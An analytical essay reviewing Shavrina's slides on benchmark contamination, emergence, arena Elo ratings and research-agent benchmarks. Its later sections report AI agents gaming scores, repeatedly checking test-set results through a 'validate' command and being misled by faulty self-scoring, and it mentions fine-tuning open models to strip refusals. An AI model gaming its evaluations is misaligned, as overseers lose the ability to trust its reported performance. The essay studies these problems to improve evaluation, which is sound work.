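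According to Shavrina's slide, translation got significantly worse when "the model was retrained" without this material. Briakou and colleagues trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without the translation pairs, rather than retraining PaLM itself. The table shows their BLEU scores for translation into English with no examples in the prompt. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

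| Languages | 1B, with pairs | 1B, without | 8B, with pairs | 8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with most data | 12.5 | 5.1 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 11 with medium data | 2.9 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| 29 with least data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| All 44 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Briakou and colleagues concluded that the effect shrinks as models get larger. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most data, the loss fell from 7.4 points in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Across all 44 languages, the loss was 1.3 points at both sizes, but it fell from about 62% of the original score to 18%. PaLM is 67 times the size of the larger model, and how much it would lose is unknown, but the trend suggests a smaller share than the slide implies.

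The translation pairs in the study were ordinary text from the web and other sources, not test questions, so they aren't contamination in the usual sense. They undermine the claim that PaLM learned to translate without training examples, which makes this the best of her three cases against the first definition of emergence. They don't invalidate its translation scores, because a model that learned from such pairs can still translate new sentences.

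### Her list of leaks, and "everybody"

Shavrina divides the known leaks into those that developers reported themselves and those that outsiders found:

| Reported by | Model | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Llama 2 | HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Developer | GPT-4 | HumanEval, DROP |
| Developer | Gemini | LAMBADA, HellaSwag |
| Outsiders | Mistral | ARC |
| Outsiders | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | MMLU |
| Outsiders | Mistral | TruthfulQA |

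The developers' reports are more trustworthy, because developers can search their own training data and have little reason to exaggerate a leak. The usual method is to search for shared runs of words, but Oren and colleagues warned that this can flag harmless overlap, such as a Wikipedia passage quoted in a test. Of the outside findings, only the one on MMLU is supported by strong figures.

Broader surveys support a weaker claim than "everybody". *PaCoST* (2024) tested a range of models on six popular benchmarks and found that each benchmark looked contaminated for at least one model. Almost every model looked contaminated on at least one benchmark, but one showed no significant evidence of contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Contamination raised scores significantly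 on ARC and HellaSwag but had little effect on MMLU, so confirming a leak isn't enough to determine how much a score is inflated.

The accidental contamination implied by "(un)knowingly" is easy to document. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the routes: copies of the test files, web pages that discuss the questions, training sets with similar questions and answers, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. The possibility of cheating is no evidence of how common it is, but cheating would be effective. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmark data, it averaged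 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so cheating achieved more than half of that gain with about 1% of the data.

Such cases are still hard to detect, even with newer methods. One method, which *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* also applied, checks the words in a test question to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model may have been trained on the text. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of leak, levels of access and stages of training.

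### How many copies does it take?

Shavrina wrote that researchers could test for memorisation of examples seen more than ten times, but that "nothing is known" about the effect of examples seen less often. She suspected that all rare tasks belong in this second group, which would make it the most important for claims of emergence. Her claim that nothing was known was too strong even then, since Oren and colleagues had detected test sets with about four copies in the training data. They also cited earlier work in which a single copy barely changed a model's scores.

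Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) have since measured the effect on larger models in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They searched their training data for overlaps with translation tests from 2023. About 10% of the test examples were already in the data by accident, so they removed these from the tests. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, adding 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining test examples at different stages of training.

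When the added text contained both the original sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and up to 30 in the larger. The larger model's gain was 2.5 times as big on average. To check whether the models had become better translators, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on 2024 test sets that had been kept out of the training data. Scores there improved by up to 26 points less, so most of the largest gains came from memory. Adding only the originals or only the translations had little consistent effect. By the end of training, copies seen early had less effect than copies spread throughout.

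The larger model was more sensitive even to a single copy, which may explain why earlier experiments on much smaller models found almost nothing.

These results also show how the effect of leaked test data can be mistaken for emergence. In the PaLM study, ordinary translation pairs made less relative difference to the larger model, but here leaked test pairs made more. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) similarly found that, on all but one benchmark, larger Llama models gained more from the same share of contaminated data. A researcher comparing small and large models on a leaked test could therefore conclude that an ability emerges with size when much of the difference is in how well each model memorized the answers.

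### What a new proof would show

Rogers and Luccioni warned that even new test questions may closely resemble something in the training data. They cited a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular benchmarks had near-duplicates in those benchmarks' own training sets. Sceptics would find it harder to attribute a model's success on open mathematical problems to contamination, because nobody has an answer that could have leaked.

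If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, and proof-checking software accepts the argument, the proof is correct whatever was in the model's training data. One such proof would refute Shavrina's conclusion if it means that contamination makes every claim about a model's abilities unreliable.

The model may still have drawn heavily on published work, but mathematicians also use known results to reach new ones, and doing this takes much more than recalling a test answer.

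Her narrower claim, about emergence, would still hold. A proof from a model trained on mathematics doesn't meet the first definition, and one model's success leaves open whether a smaller model could have done the same.

Proving a new theorem would not validate a model's benchmark scores, because the model could still have answered some MMLU questions from memory. A proof also shows only that the model succeeded once, while a benchmark score is meant to measure how often it succeeds. Shavrina's slides attribute abilities to models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and the evidence for those models is still the old test scores.

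## How should evaluation change when models saturate the tests?

On a slide about measuring progress in 2024, Shavrina lists the methods researchers have used since 1950 and adds, "This is all not enough now!" Her list runs from the Turing test through perplexity, single tasks and benchmarks to large collections of tasks.

### From the imitation game to BIG-bench

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman in another room each claim to be the woman, and an interrogator questions them to work out who is telling the truth. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Shavrina cites two early objections. Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that a player could win without intelligence, and that imitation is only one of the things thinking beings do. Purtill wrote in 1971 that the game was "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer".

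Later variants of the Turing test replaced open conversation with narrower tests. Winograd's sentences test common sense, and the "minimum intelligent signal test" measures the share of hard yes/no questions answered correctly. Others require expert knowledge or humour. Shavrina's list of the ideas researchers can implement (logic, yes/no questions, specific questions and humour) resembles a benchmark's task list. Russian SuperGLUE covers logic with RWSD and yes/no questions with DaNetQA.

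Perplexity, which she dates to 2000, measures how well a model predicts a text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute and needs no test questions, but a model can predict text well and still answer questions badly.

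Single tasks followed in the 2010s, and then GLUE and SuperGLUE. Shavrina places these two in the 2020s, although they date from 2018 and 2019. BIG-bench, with more than 200 tasks, and HELM, another large collection, came out in 2022. They took her 2021 argument for variety about as far as it can go. But a larger collection only delays saturation, and the BIG-bench tasks are public, so they can leak into training data.

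### A test for each stage of training

She argues that models need new kinds of evaluation because developers now train them in stages. Saturation isn't her main reason. She names many kinds of test without assigning each one to a stage, so the last column below suggests one plausible match.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection | Perplexity; tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt |
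| Instruction tuning | Instructions and dialogues with good replies | Tasks stated in plain words, without examples |
| Preference training | Human judgements, or a model's imitation of them | Votes by people; automatic measures that agree with those votes |

The argument is sound. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions, and therefore fail a test on facts it has learned. Preference training can make answers more pleasant to read without making them more accurate.

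For the last stage, Shavrina writes, "If we put in human values, we need to include that in evaluation." She would use automatic measures that track human judgement, with real people as a check. Choosing those people is harder. Elsewhere in the deck she complains that alignment, the effort to make models follow human values, draws on too narrow a range of values and represents few cultures, and votes from whoever visits a website don't correct that.

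### How an arena rating moves

Shavrina proposes combining an "ELO rating on Human judgement" with the results of specific benchmarks. Her example of such a rating is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie.

Elo ratings come from chess. If the models' ratings are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected score of model A is

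*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

After the vote, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1200 points, B has 1000 and *K* is 32. A's expected score, *E*, is 0.76.

| Vote | A's new rating | B's new rating |
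|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1207.7 | 992.3 |
| Tie | 1191.7 | 1008.3 |
| B wins | 1175.7 | 1024.3 |

An upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result. The order of the votes also matters. If A wins the first vote and B the second, A ends at 1182.9, but in the reverse order it ends at 1185.1. For this reason, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) left Elo out of their experiments in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. Chatbot Arena later replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve for the chance of a win but fits all the votes at once.

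Unlike a fixed test, an arena has no answer key to memorise, because visitors keep bringing new prompts, and no maximum score, so a better model can always rise above the current leader. But ratings measure only which answers people prefer, so a model that gains 50 points may have become more knowledgeable or just more agreeable.

### What the arena's critics found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. There is no evidence that Shavrina had any part in this testing. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, as they disclosed.

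To see what a company gains by choosing its best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, and a company's best score is partly luck. If 27 identical copies each had a 95% margin of 21 points, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high. Real variants also differ in quality, which adds to the gain. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. The study's simulation is less useful because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

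Developers also get training data from the arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built to resemble the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This resembles contamination, except that the model learns what arena users tend to ask and prefer instead of the answers to specific test questions.

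They recommended that the organisers ban companies from withdrawing scores, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, show models to voters more evenly, and remove models under public rules that apply equally to all. Those changes would end the selective reporting, but companies could still train on the prompts visitors send their models.

Pairwise voting has another weakness that rules about access can't fix. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-writing models. Two measures that count edits put most of the damaged versions near the bottom, but the pairwise ranking hardly changed, because a pairwise comparison, like a rank, doesn't measure the size of the gap. Their comparisons were automatic, but human votes have the same limitation. This supports Shavrina's pairing of votes with benchmarks, since a benchmark can test for rare failures directly.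 She doesn't explain how to combine a rating with a percentage, though *Vote'n'Rank* addressed this kind of problem by comparing ranks.

### Her three remedies

Shavrina ends the deck with three things that could help: transparent data; open models, code and licences; and research on generalisation, safety and limitations.

Publishing training data would be the most effective measure against leaks, because anyone could search it for test questions instead of guessing from a model's behaviour. Benchmark organisers could still keep their answer keys private, as those of MERA do. But a search for matching words would miss paraphrases and translations, as well as anything a model learned from the outputs of another model that had trained on the test. Developers also have reasons to refuse, since the data may include copyrighted or personal text and rivals could copy their approach. A developer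 could instead let an independent auditor search the data without publishing it, which would help with leaks but not with the wider research that Shavrina wants.

Open models let outsiders repeat a test on a fixed version and read the probabilities that the order test needs. But access to a model doesn't reveal its training data, so researchers still can't confirm whether Mistral-7B, which anyone can download, was trained on ARC. Openness also limits how long a safety result remains valid. Shavrina describes how users remove an open model's restrictions by fine-tuning it on instructions without refusals, and gives a version of Mixtral as an example. The original model's safety score is weak evidence of how safe such a copy is. She sees the freedom to change a model as a benefit, and argues that good alignment research needs to start from an unaligned model.

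Research on generalisation would address what a benchmark score predicts about performance on new tasks. Shavrina's list of open problems includes whether researchers can forecast which tasks models will solve, whether models combine simple skills into complex ones, and which unsolved tasks evaluators should prepare for now. This research is the most important remedy for saturated tests but the least developed, since she proposes no particular experiment. It also would not protect existing tests from leaking.

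### Questions a model can answer but not learn

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes a different approach, which would work even if developers kept their data secret. A language model converts a question into numbers, layer by layer, and uses them to write its answer. The paper proposes publishing some of those numbers instead of the question, namely the KV cache (stored values the model uses to process later words) and the last word's state in the next-to-last layer. The correct answers would be in plain text. Ordinary training needs the words of the question, so a company that collected the file by accident would gain nothing from it.

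The cached numbers are specific to one "anchor" model, and translating them for every other model may introduce errors. Storage is manageable, since the cache for 100,000 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. Attackers have recovered the original text from such caches in models with an older form of attention, though less successfully in newer models.

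Two further problems seem more serious. Readers couldn't inspect the questions, so a faulty item such as BoolQ's shower-gel question could go unnoticed. The scheme also appears to prevent accidental contamination better than cheating. If a model can answer from the stored numbers, its developer can also calculate the probability it assigns to the published answer, and could adjust its weights to raise that probability without seeing the question. The approach also needs access to a model's internals, which brings back the need for openness.

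The alternatives have drawbacks too. Fully private tests are expensive and hard for outsiders to check, and questions sent to a commercial model reach its developer. Constantly refreshed tests make it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's. But both can be used for tasks that don't fit the stored-number format well, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Shavrina's work has since moved to such tasks.

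### Research as the test

Shavrina is one of 17 authors on *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out research over many steps. Its 13 tasks include predicting house prices, speeding up a logic solver and writing a strategy for a repeated game. The agent receives working but mediocre code and tries to improve it. The models of early 2025 usually did so by finding better settings rather than inventing new methods.

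A "validate" command weakened the test by letting agents check their score on the test set as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever changes happened to suit that data.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026; Shavrina is one of 37 authors) removed both the starting code and the access to test scores. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and range from question answering to predicting the properties of molecules. An agent gets a task description, training data and 24 hours with one high-end graphics processor (GPU). It must write code that trains a model, then submit predictions for test items whose answers it can't see.

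Scores measure how much of the remaining error an agent removes. Each raw score *s* becomes φ(*s*) = −log<sub>10</sub>|*s* − *s*<sub>opt</sub>|, where *s*<sub>opt</sub> is the best possible score. The benchmark then rescales φ so that the worst result seen is 0 and the best published result is 1. Suppose the worst accuracy is 50%, the published best is 90% and an agent reaches 80%. The φ values are 0.30, 1.00 and 0.70, so the agent scores (0.70 − 0.30)/(1.00 − 0.30), or 0.57. Without the logarithm it would score 0.75.

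The best of 14 agents averaged 0.40. On an Elo-type scale, it scored at most 1146, against 1674 for the published results, which implies the published result would win about 95% of comparisons. In at least one run, agents beat the published result on four tasks. The abstract UCL ELLIS posted for Shavrina's talk on 18 March 2026 repeats this finding and describes the benchmark as "unsaturated".

In both places, "human state of the art" means the best model researchers had published, not how well people do the task. Some of these marks were easy to beat. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the mark was 85%, from a 2020 paper. On forecasting ride-share data, the mark came from a general model that had not trained on that dataset, while the agent's model had. Shavrina and Malykh's complaint about uneven human baselines applies here too.

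### Do research tasks escape saturation and leaks?

Scores rose quickly after the talk, as two papers Shavrina co-authored show. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) beat the published result on six tasks. By August, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 0.684 for its basic agent and 0.729 when the agent ran small pilot experiments before choosing which idea to test in full. The February and August figures may not be strictly comparable, since the zero point depends on the worst run in the pool, but most of the gap to the published results had closed within six months.

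An average of 1 wouldn't mean saturation, because agents can score higher. The logarithm also stretches the scale near the top, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. That helps only if the test can measure the difference. On 1,000 questions, going from 99% to 99.9% means making one error instead of ten, and a few mistakes in the answer key would obscure that improvement. A perfect score has no finite value under the formula.

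Lupidi and colleagues call their tasks "uncontaminated", which is too strong. The datasets are public, and one, SICK, dates from 2014. Having the agent write code that trains a model guards against contamination better than having it answer directly, because an agent that remembers a few answers gains little. But the language model behind the agent may have been trained on the paper that set the record. On *MLGym*'s scale of abilities, matching the best published result counts as level 2 of 5 only if the agent had no access to that paper.

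Answers can also leak through the models that an agent uses as tools. In the runs by Foster and colleagues, one agent reached 94.1% on WinoGrande by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model, and another reached 95.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, by prompting a smaller one. Either model's training data could have included those public test questions.

Agents can game a score without any leak. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw faulty evaluation code produce perfect validation scores, which misdirected the rest of the search. To prevent this, they set the data split in advance, hid the labels and had a separate program do the scoring. On 30 data-science competitions, agents that scored themselves went from the 57th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours to the 56th after 72. With hidden scoring, agents rose from the 72nd to the 76th over the same period.

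This protection requires a lot of compute. Running twenty tasks ten times each takes 200 GPUs a full day, so few outsiders can check a result, even though the tasks and evaluation code are open.
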